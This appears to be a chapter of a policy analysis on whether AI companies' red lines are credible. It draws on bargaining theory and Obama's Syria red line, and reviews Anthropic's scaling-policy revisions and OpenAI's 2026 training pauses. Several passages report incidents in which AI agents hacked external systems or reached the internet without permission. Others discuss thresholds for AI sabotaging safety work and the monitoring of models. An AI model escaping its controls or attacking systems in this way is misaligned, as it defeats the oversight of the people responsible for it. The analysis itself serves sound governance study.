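Some actions, such as mobilising an army, cost money whatever happens next and also improve a country's chances in a war. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) showed that bluffing can be worthwhile once a model includes both effects, whereas leaders never bluff in Fearon's models. An AI company that builds its safeguards early is in a similar position. It cannot recover the money, but if one of its AI models then reaches the red line, the company can expect a shorter halt and so has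 less reason to avoid one.

### The gain, the penalty and the chance of discovery

People who don't trust a company can still believe its promise to stop if breaking the promise would not pay. Let G be what the company would gain by carrying on, C what it would lose if somebody caught it, and p the chance of that. The promise is credible when

G < p × C

The house buyer meets this condition easily. He could gain at most $4,000 by breaking his word, and he would certainly lose $5,000. The table shows the same test for an invented AI company, in millions of dollars.

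| Situation | G | C | p | p × C | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside inspection | 100 | 300 | 20% | 60 | No |
| Outside inspectors visit | 100 | 300 | 50% | 150 | Yes |
| A rival is about to release a similar model | 250 | 300 | 50% | 150 | No |
| Inspectors work inside the company | 250 | 300 | 90% | 270 | Yes |
| The winner will take most of the market | 1,000 | 300 | 90% | 270 | No |

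Competition raises G, because a company that stops loses customers to those that carry on. Inspection raises p, but p cannot exceed 100 per cent, so in the last row even perfect inspection would not make the promise credible unless the penalty also rose above $1 billion. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause came under this kind of competitive pressure. Rivals can reduce the pressure by agreeing to stop together, though each then has to believe that the others will stop.

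The threat of punishment must be credible too, because a regulator may catch a company and still not punish it. Suppose the inspectors in the fourth row find 90 per cent of breaches, but the regulator fines the company for only half of those, perhaps because hospitals already depend on the model. The expected penalty falls from $270 million to $135 million, and the promise stops being credible again.

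A company can still keep a promise that fails this test, out of conviction or because its leaders are frightened of what they have built. But outsiders then have to judge the leaders' character, and those leaders may leave.

### Do leaders pay for backing down?

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home after making a threat and then backing down. If that damage would be severe, making a threat in public leaves the leader less free to back down. Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises, because a leader who expects heavy punishment for bluffing will avoid making the threat.

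Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, got round this with survey experiments. He told Americans about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded either way, but 49 per cent of people disapproved of the president who had made the empty threat, compared with 33 per cent for the one who had stayed out. Disapproval was higher if the president had escalated further before backing down.

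Later researchers questioned what this gap of 16 percentage points measures. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) attributed part of it to disapproval of threatening force at all, not of failing to follow through. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argued that people in surveys dislike inconsistent politicians on any subject, so the result may reveal little about foreign policy. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) pointed out that Tomz did not compare how much support a president would lose by backing down with how much he would lose by going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by backing down and 30 by fighting will back down.

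The historical evidence is weaker still. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) searched crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. Leaders nearly always kept their threats vague enough to escape from, and voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it was consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for not carrying out a threat to fight. Their method could miss cases where fear of punishment kept a leader from bluffing, but a large effect would probably have left more traces.

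For a threat to work, the people it is aimed at must also know that the leader making it would lose support at home by backing down. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 1,404 Americans about an invented country in dispute with the United States over a military base. The share who thought the country's citizens would approve of their leader was 28.6 percentage points lower if he had threatened to remove the base by force and then done nothing than if he had made no threat. Whether he was a dictator or led a democracy made no significant difference. So ordinary people do understand that backing down loses a leader support, though Nikita Khrushchev apparently gave little thought to President Kennedy's domestic audience during the Cuban missile crisis.

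An AI red line is usually a promise to refrain, not a threat to fight. Levy and colleagues reasoned that if people value consistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it (*Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, 2015). The same logic would apply to a company that promised to hold back a model and then released it. But many of its customers would welcome the model, much as a public that opposes a war welcomes its leader backing down. A company's reputation can add something to C, but probably not enough to outweigh a large gain.

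### The red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012 a reporter asked President Obama whether he might use the US military to secure Syria's chemical weapons. According to the White House transcript, Obama replied that a red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" and that this "would change my calculus". He also spoke of "enormous consequences", but he did not say what they would be or how many weapons would count as "a whole bunch".

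In June 2013 the US government concluded that Syrian forces had since used sarin, a nerve agent, in several small attacks, killing perhaps 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising more military support to the rebels.

On 21 August 2013, a year and a day after Obama's remark, rockets carrying sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The White House's *President Obama Speaks on Syria* (2013) put the death toll at more than a thousand people, including hundreds of children. Ten days after the attack, Obama said he had decided the United States should strike but would ask Congress first. Larotonda and Garcia's *President Obama Seeks Congressional Approval for Syria Action* (2013) reported that he believed he could act without Congress's approval. He was also "far from assured" of winning the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama calls for congressional approval for military strike on Syria*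 (2013). By early September, according to a transcript published by Outlook India, he was telling reporters, "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line," referring to the treaty banning chemical weapons.

Congress never held a final vote. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and in mid-September Russia and the United States agreed on terms. Syria joined the treaty and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2026), which oversees the treaty, has confirmed that all the declared chemicals removed from Syria in 2014 were destroyed. Its inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

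People still disagree about whether the red line failed. Obama later said he was proud of the decision not to strike, while his former defence secretary Leon Panetta thought the decision had damaged American credibility. The line failed to deter the attack. But the threat of airstrikes helped to remove a stockpile that airstrikes could not have safely destroyed, even though Congress looked likely to refuse permission for them. Syria's government apparently thought it was worth giving up the stockpile to avoid strikes that might never have come.

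Syria did not give up all its chemical weapons. Government forces used them again, including sarin in 2017, and the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in 2024, the new government let inspectors look further. They found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), and had information about more than 100 suspected sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). Inspectors had been able to verify what Syria declared much more easily than they could find what it hid, and they would face the same difficulty with an AI company's declared and secret models.

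The episode also fits Snyder and Borghard's account of audience costs. Most Americans opposed a strike, as Obama acknowledged at a press conference in St Petersburg that September (Time's *Obama Admits Public Opposition To Syria Strike (Transcript)*). Carrying out the threat might have hurt him more politically at home than dropping it.

### Precise lines and vague lines

Obama might have done better with a precise line, such as a promise to bomb specified airfields after any use of sarin. But an adversary may take a clear line as permission for everything short of it, a drawback the French strategist Bruno Tertrais discussed in *Drawing Red Lines Right* (2014). In a speech in January 1950, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defence perimeter in Asia that excluded South Korea. North Korea invaded that June, though historians disagree about how much the speech mattered.

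A vague line leaves the adversary unsure what is safe, which may make it cautious. But the uncertainty also gives it a reason to test the line with something small, as Syria's forces may have been doing in early 2013. Each small step that draws no response makes the next one look safer.

The political scientist Daniel Altman argued in *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) that states get round each other's red lines by looking for gaps, places where a line is imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify, and taking what they can there without openly crossing it. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to West Berlin, which put pressure on the Western powers without attacking them. They responded by flying supplies over the blockade, which also avoided using force first and left Moscow to choose between shooting down the aircraft and letting them through.

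AI red lines have similar gaps. If a company must stop when a model raises novices' success at a simulated attack by 10 percentage points, it can still release a model that raises their success by 9. It can also release two models that are each below the limit but exceed it when used together. If the line forbids only "significant" help, the company can keep releasing models that are each slightly more helpful than the last until somebody objects.

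Schelling preferred precise limits, even partly arbitrary ones, because any room for judgement lets both sides avoid an unpleasant confrontation. But he also warned against staking everything on a single critical point, and proposed attaching small penalties to small steps. Someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog should threaten a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. The man can then see after one step that the threat is real, and nobody has to decide exactly how close he may get.

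Under the escalation ladder described earlier, a company must start an expensive trial at 3 points, restrict access at 6 and stop at 10, so it gains less by staying just below 10. It could still edge up to each threshold, but each one it crosses brings more scrutiny.

### Deterring a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could use threats of sabotage to deter one another from racing for AI dominance. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, covertly at first and more forcefully if that failed. They thought the great powers were already in this position, since large data centres are hard to defend. They wanted governments to make the arrangement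 more stable by stating clearly what would provoke a response.

The threat is more credible than Obama's in one respect, because a government that believes its survival is at stake has a strong reason to carry it out.

But the trigger is hard to see, as Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A spy can count chips and buildings, but a better algorithm may need fewer of both. A data centre full of AI agents improving their successors may look much like one that answers customers' questions. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for weeks, with the company's help, and still could not measure its speed-up precisely. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge a rival's hidden project with less evidence, and perhaps in less time.

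Deterrence weakens when a country misses a rival's real bids for dominance, and also when it mistakes ordinary projects for bids. Suppose a country would lose 100 units if its project were sabotaged and gain 40 from a bid for dominance. If its rival sabotages 80 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of ordinary projects, making a bid raises the chance of sabotage by 70 percentage points. The expected loss rises by 70, which is more than the gain, so the country should hold back. If the rival sabotages 60 per cent of real bids and 40 per cent of ordinary projects, a bid raises the expected loss by only 20. The country might as well try for dominance, since it faces a 40 per cent chance of sabotage even if it holds back.

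In the credibility condition, p therefore has to mean how much crossing the line increases the chance of punishment. Inspections could raise p by clearing ordinary projects as well as exposing dangerous ones. A more visible trigger, such as building an undeclared data centre above a certain size, could also raise it, though a country could then do dangerous research in a declared data centre.

### Promising not to use an advantage

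Deterrence by sabotage assumes that no country would trust another with superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked whether the United States could earn some of that trust. They worried that China or Russia might start a war to stop American AI development if either country expected it to give the United States overwhelming military power. The United States could try to prevent such a war by committing, before it had that power, never to use it to threaten another country's survival.

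Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't work here. A peaceful United States would pay a lot to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would pay at least as much, because avoiding the war would also give it a chance to dominate everyone. A rival therefore cannot tell from the spending which of the two it is facing.

In Patell and Guest's model, tying hands works if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination. Their condition leaves out the chance of discovery, which is reasonable because a country would notice if it were conquered. But the gain could be enormous, and the usual penalties might shrink as American power grew. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and other states might no longer be able to punish the United States at all. The people in charge could also change, or their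 intentions could change once domination was within reach.

Some of Patell and Guest's proposals are fairly ordinary. Congress could demand earlier notice of covert operations, and the Defense Department could stop hiding AI-derived weapons programmes from most of the legislators who oversee it. Even these need careful drafting. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress before a "significant armed conflict" covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. That definition might exclude an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

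A much more drastic proposal is for the United States to keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it attacked. This resembles the foreign data centres in Plan A. The arrangement wouldn't depend on voters' goodwill, but somebody would have to decide how many chips are enough. An aggressive United States might also try to seize the chips during the attack, so the host would need to be able to destroy them quickly.

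Patell and Guest also considered penalties that take effect automatically, citing the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If any party to the deal formally complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Because the sanctions would return by default, a permanent member could not block them with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

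American promises of restraint may not need to be perfect. Suppose a rival thinks that being dominated would be ten times as bad as fighting a war now. It should attack only if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of domination. If it is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, American restraint has to bring the chance of abuse below 10 per cent. But suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that such power is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first. The chance that the United States gains this power is then 18 per cent, so the rival can tolerate up to a 55 per cent chance that the United States would abuse it. Modest measures might be enough to keep the risk below that level. As AI improves, however, the rival's doubts about the technology will probably shrink, and promises that were good enough in 2026 may no longer be enough.

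### Devices that bind

AI companies can use more familiar devices than chips held abroad, and each changes a different part of the condition.

| Device | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Raises the penalty and prevents the company from cancelling it | Officials decline to enforce the law, or legislators repeal it |
| Contract | Lets customers, insurers or suppliers sue or withdraw | The other party agrees to release the company |
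| Outside auditors | Raise the chance of discovery | The company restricts their access or chooses lenient ones |
| Published reasons | Let outsiders compare a decision with the promise | The company redacts the evidence or writes vaguely |
| Money at stake | Makes part of the penalty certain once auditors report a breach | The gain from continuing outgrows the deposit |

Schelling described being open to lawsuits as the power to make a promise. Nobody would lend to a corporation they could not sue. A company that wants others to believe it will keep a red line could likewise give a customer or insurer the right to damages if it crosses that line.

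The credibility condition also gives a rough estimate of how large a deposit would have to be. The company facing a rival's release could gain $250 million by carrying on, with a 50 per cent chance that inspectors would catch it, so the total penalty must exceed $500 million. It already stands to lose $300 million, so it would need to deposit just over $200 million with an independent party, who would give the money away if auditors reported a breach. If the gain rose to $1 billion and inspectors caught 90 per cent of breaches, the deposit would have to exceed $811 million. A fixed deposit could soon become too small, so tying it to the company's revenue or market value would be better.

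Someone still has to decide to impose the penalty, perhaps on a company whose products millions of people use. Legislators could adopt a default like the Iran deal's, so that a company's permission to train stronger models would lapse every few months unless an independent auditor renewed it. Officials who wanted to ignore a violation would then have to sign something to let the company continue.

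## What did AI companies do when their own red lines came close?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their red lines without deposits or automatic penalties, so each company could largely decide what to do when a model came close to one. Anthropic's record is easier to follow because it has published every version of its policy and its reasons for most of the changes.

### Anthropic's first test

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Level 2 applied to weaker models. A model that could help someone make dangerous weapons needed level 3, which had stronger protection against misuse and theft. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the policy implied that Anthropic would pause. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but deliberately left level 4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the dangers.

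A year later, Anthropic checked whether it had kept its own rules. It admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one field, it had not designed the tests to show the safety margin that the policy required. It thought these lapses had posed minimal risk. It then allowed itself six months between rounds of tests instead of three, and dropped the requirement for an exact margin. The reasons were plausible, since rushed tests can miss things and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. But a company that relaxes rules after breaking them can appear to comply without changing what it does.

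The line on biological weapons was the first to come close. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that it was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards as a precaution, before it had proof that they were needed. To meet the standard, it had developed more accurate classifiers, and some other companies later built similar ones. Anthropic credits its policy with making these safeguards a condition of launching a model. If the company's own account is accurate, this if-then commitment worked much as its designers had hoped.

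In the same month Anthropic also made level 3 easier to meet. The security standard had never covered employees secretly working for a highly sophisticated state, and a revision now excluded all sophisticated insiders. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a biological catastrophe would probably require many people to have access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft, and few employees could steal a model anyway. This reasoning may well be right, but Anthropic reached its conclusion just when it first had to meet the standard, and outsiders could not tell whether it would have done so otherwise.

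### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy" any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This promise, which had made the policy famous, stayed in it until February 2026.

The promise had always had an exception, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explained in their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help to prevent. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader: Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many people seem to have thought that the promise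 was binding. Williams and Freund criticised Anthropic for not correcting them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. It lists four thresholds and, for each, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what Anthropic thinks every developer should do.

| Threshold | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends to all developers |
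|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its level 3 protections, or better ones | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves will become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| AI helps experts make new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
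| AI has enough access to sabotage safety work | Report on the AI's abilities, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the AI will not do so |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up important research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers hostile states, the company's own staff and the AI itself |

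The change affected stronger safeguards that Anthropic would have needed later and did not weaken any that it already had in place. For example, security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now a recommendation Anthropic makes to the industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if its rivals lagged behind, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

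In return, Anthropic added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not promise to reach. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company explains how dangerous its models are and why it is carrying on. If it justifies carrying on mainly by pointing to risks that other developers create anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must both approve the report.

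The promise to pause has been reduced to two promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which at first meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
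| All rivals that have or will soon have one can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| Some rival is close and cannot make that argument | Nothing |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The third row follows from the two above it, though it is not in the appendix. It describes a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for and the one in which people might most want somebody to stop.

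Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it could pause whenever it thought best. Later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for new biological weapons as the point where AI could replace one of the few hundred specialists whose skills such a project would otherwise need. By July the appendix contained a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix did not cover, but this describes an attitude, so nobody could show that the company had broken it.

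### Reasons and objections

Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the overall risk. It argued that if it stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic also gave some reasons that reflected badly on its original plan. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince governments and rivals that the danger was real, but its public case was weak because it was unsure whether models had crossed the thresholds. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competition than safety. Some of the future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The RAND Corporation had judged the highest of its five levels of security "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its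 own safety levels 4 and 5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer made the case for if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. He explained the company's reasoning in a post, which Williams and Freund summarised. He argued in part that the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have led to very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

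If that was the problem, a milder policy should have made Anthropic more willing to admit that it was near a red line. The evidence since then is mixed. In August 2026, the public version of its Risk Report sounded more reassuring about the pace of research than the private version. But in November, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, although it could probably have argued for waiting.

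Critics had relied on the promise, and some complained that Anthropic had made it sound firmer than it was. They now had reason to doubt the company's new commitments too. Williams and Freund shared some of these worries. Breaking a clear promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and keeping it would have been a striking signal that Anthropic thought the danger was real. Publishing a report that the risk is too high but the company will carry on anyway would have much less effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies, and some might now use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken theirs.

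They also thought that a company that blames competition for its choices should campaign harder for regulation, and that it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for the safety goals in its roadmap.

Their first reaction was "rather negative", but they came to see the change more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. Using the exception would tempt the company to claim that it was adding little to the danger others were creating. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly, partly because they had never expected the company to pause.

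The argument for honesty is good, but version 3.0 doesn't remove the temptation to carry on. Anthropic can still justify doing so by comparing itself with its rivals, although its board and the trust must now agree. A fourth option was to announce the change some months before the promise lapsed, so that legislators and other companies had time to respond.

The dispute doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much money. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, nine months after it dropped the promise. Investors may not have cared about the promise, or may have been glad that the company dropped it. Either way, the harm from lost trust was small compared with what the company stood to gain by continuing to compete.

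### Honest revision or moved goalposts?

Every company will need to revise its policy as it learns more, and every revision that loosens a rule will look suspicious to some people. Outsiders can check who gained from the change and whether the company gave notice, published its reasons, and had already written a rule for how to make changes.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect the day it was announced, so the public had no advance notice. The policy allows this, since the company only has to publish a new version by the date it takes effect.

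Anthropic did much better at giving reasons. It admitted which of its hopes had failed, and outsiders could check several of its claims, such as the one about RAND's security levels. But Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 no longer covered nuclear and radiological weapons and that Anthropic had not explained why.

Anthropic also gained from the change. For any model above the entry-level researcher threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

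In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and the new Risk Reports cover much of the same material. So the company was spared an obligation it was about to face, but kept doing much of the work voluntarily.

Under Anthropic's rule for changing its policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The rule does not limit what they may change or when. The company set a stricter standard for its roadmap, where it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it has failed to reach it. If that standard had also applied to the thresholds, Anthropic would have had to explain how its February change was different.

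The standard does not seem to have harmed the roadmap. One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the hundreds of outsiders who compete for the company's rewards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic had said it was moderately confident of reaching the goal, and it judged the result itself.

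Asking who gained is probably the most useful of these checks, because a company can find good reasons for almost any change. But a change that helps the company may still be right. Longer notice would make this easier to judge, because a company that must announce a looser rule six months ahead can't easily tailor it to a model it is about to finish.

### The acceleration threshold

The threshold that remained, for AI that automates or speeds up research, was also the hardest to define. In version 3.0 Anthropic set it at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers asked whether this meant twice the progress or twice the researcher productivity, and in April the company clarified that it meant twice the progress.

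Anthropic gave an example of the difference between doubling the pace of AI progress and doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and better algorithms make it three times as useful, for a ninefold gain in effective computing power. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so the pace doubles if that gain comes in one year. If computing power still only triples that year, better algorithms must supply a 27-fold gain, which would normally take three years. Researchers would probably have to become far more than twice as productive to achieve that.

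By July, Anthropic could reach the threshold in a second way, if AI became able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was doing much of the research but overall progress stayed level because new ideas were getting harder to find. Its reason was that the trend might then continue.

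The change made the threshold harder to reach and took effect a week before 15 July, the assessment date for the models in Anthropic's August report. Even so, Anthropic did not stay below the threshold for long. Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, not observe one, so the threshold can work as a leading indicator.

As Anthropic prepared to sell shares in the autumn, it warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Its reason, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), was "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In a document dated one day earlier that described its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have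 met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, since one concerned a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Where Anthropic made its declaration may also have mattered, because investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus but have little recourse if its safety policy is vague.

The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy called for security projects, logs of AI development, tests of the models' goals and outside review of the company's reports. Anthropic had started the security projects by April and had met its target for finding jailbreaks in October. The declaration may not have made outside review compulsory at once, because that duty applies to reports on models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its declaration on models it expected to build.

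The appendix on competitors probably didn't require a delay either. OpenAI was so close behind or ahead that Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no rival would soon have a similar model. After the attack by OpenAI's agents that summer, Anthropic also couldn't easily have been sure that all its rivals had the risk under control.

Under the policy that Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February, a similar finding would have required the company to keep the risk acceptable or pause, unless it used the exception for careless rivals. Version 3.0 therefore made a real difference in less than nine months, sooner than readers might have expected from Anthropic's remark that the situation had not yet arisen.

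### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to Ortutay, he said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the decision, and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make later ones more capable.

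The delay applies only to pretraining. The AI Futures Project added the delay to its model for forecasting AI progress. Lifland reported that it pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate he thought was slightly too low.

The estimated loss is only two to three days over six weeks because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its other research. Researchers can keep finding better methods in the meantime and use them when the run begins. The loss is equivalent to research continuing at about 94 per cent of its usual speed. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about what drives progress, and a different model might give a week or more. But the delay would matter much to the overall pace of AI only if the estimate were very wrong.

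The 14-day wait could have a larger effect, although it sounds shorter. It applies each time a better model is ready, so the lost days add up, and it interrupts the process by which AI speeds up its own development. Lifland's group estimated that keeping the rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The group estimated roughly proportionate delays for the longer wait that Amodei wants in law. In this model, a waiting rule delays automated research by about the length of the wait, while pretraining must be postponed by two to three weeks to delay it by one day.

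Both measures will disappoint people who want AI to slow down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) called even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate". He thought the company sometimes does the right thing when it goes against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

But Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic's staff use the six weeks well, they gain time to prepare for one powerful model and lose only a few days of progress, which would be a very good trade. Because so little progress is lost, the delay also tells outsiders little about how Anthropic would behave if stopping meant losing much more. The wait may be more useful as practice. Lifland welcomed it partly for that reason, and a company that has tried 14 days will know more about what 60 would involve.

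### OpenAI's pauses

By August 2026 OpenAI had two reasons to slow down, and its written policy covered only one of them.

The first case was the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped many research runs in which its models could execute code or reach the internet, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said it wanted time to meet its own standards for security and monitoring. It did not cite a rule requiring a pause after an incident, and it said it needed an approach that went beyond its current policy.

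The second reason was Astra, a model that OpenAI determined on 7 August might have reached the critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its policy required. OpenAI also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only in training and testing. Such monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity itself. Much work on Astra stopped until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, but work that already met the new standard continued.

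This is better evidence for red lines than anything in Anthropic's record since May 2025. OpenAI had written the line years earlier, and it acted on preliminary evidence even though doing so was expensive. But the line didn't stop all work on the model, and OpenAI decided for itself which work was safe enough to continue.

In September, an OpenAI agent again reached the internet without permission during a test. The company paused training its most advanced models for the second time in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its controls and after further attempts to break through them.

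OpenAI paused in response to a failure, whereas Anthropic said in November that its pause was not a response to one. OpenAI also tied the end of its pause to a condition, while Anthropic announced a minimum length. A condition protects better against restarting too early, at least if somebody independent checks that it has been met. Outsiders can verify a minimum length more easily, but a company can wait six weeks without fixing anything.

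OpenAI also wrote a much smaller red line after the July attack. If its monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule specifies the evidence, the people and the deadline, which the promises about whole models mostly do not. It is also far easier to obey, because stopping one task for an hour causes very little disruption.

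### Did the rules or the people decide?

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks during the summer, after two incidents of its own. The table compares this pause with the other cases and shows what seems to have led to each action.

| Date | Action | Written line or judgement? |
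|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds level 3 safeguards | Written line, applied as a precaution |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Judgement, after an incident |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks | Judgement, after incidents |
| August 2026 | OpenAI slows work on Astra | Written line |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training again | Judgement, with a stated condition for restarting |
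| November 2026 | Anthropic declares its acceleration threshold met | Written line, which did not require a pause |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining and tries a 14-day wait | Judgement |

The written lines mostly led to safeguards and disclosures, and in Astra's case to slower development. Most outright pauses were judgement calls, usually made after something had gone wrong. The companies' main thresholds concern what a model can do, so they were little help when the problem was something models had already done. An escalation condition for incidents would have filled that gap.

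These cases may make judgement look more reliable than it is. Companies announce their pauses, but nobody lists the times they should have paused and did not. The two summer pauses also overlapped with a public outcry and an open letter from the companies' own employees, so neither company had to stop while the other seemed to be pressing on. A company might decide differently if it were the only one with a reason to stop.

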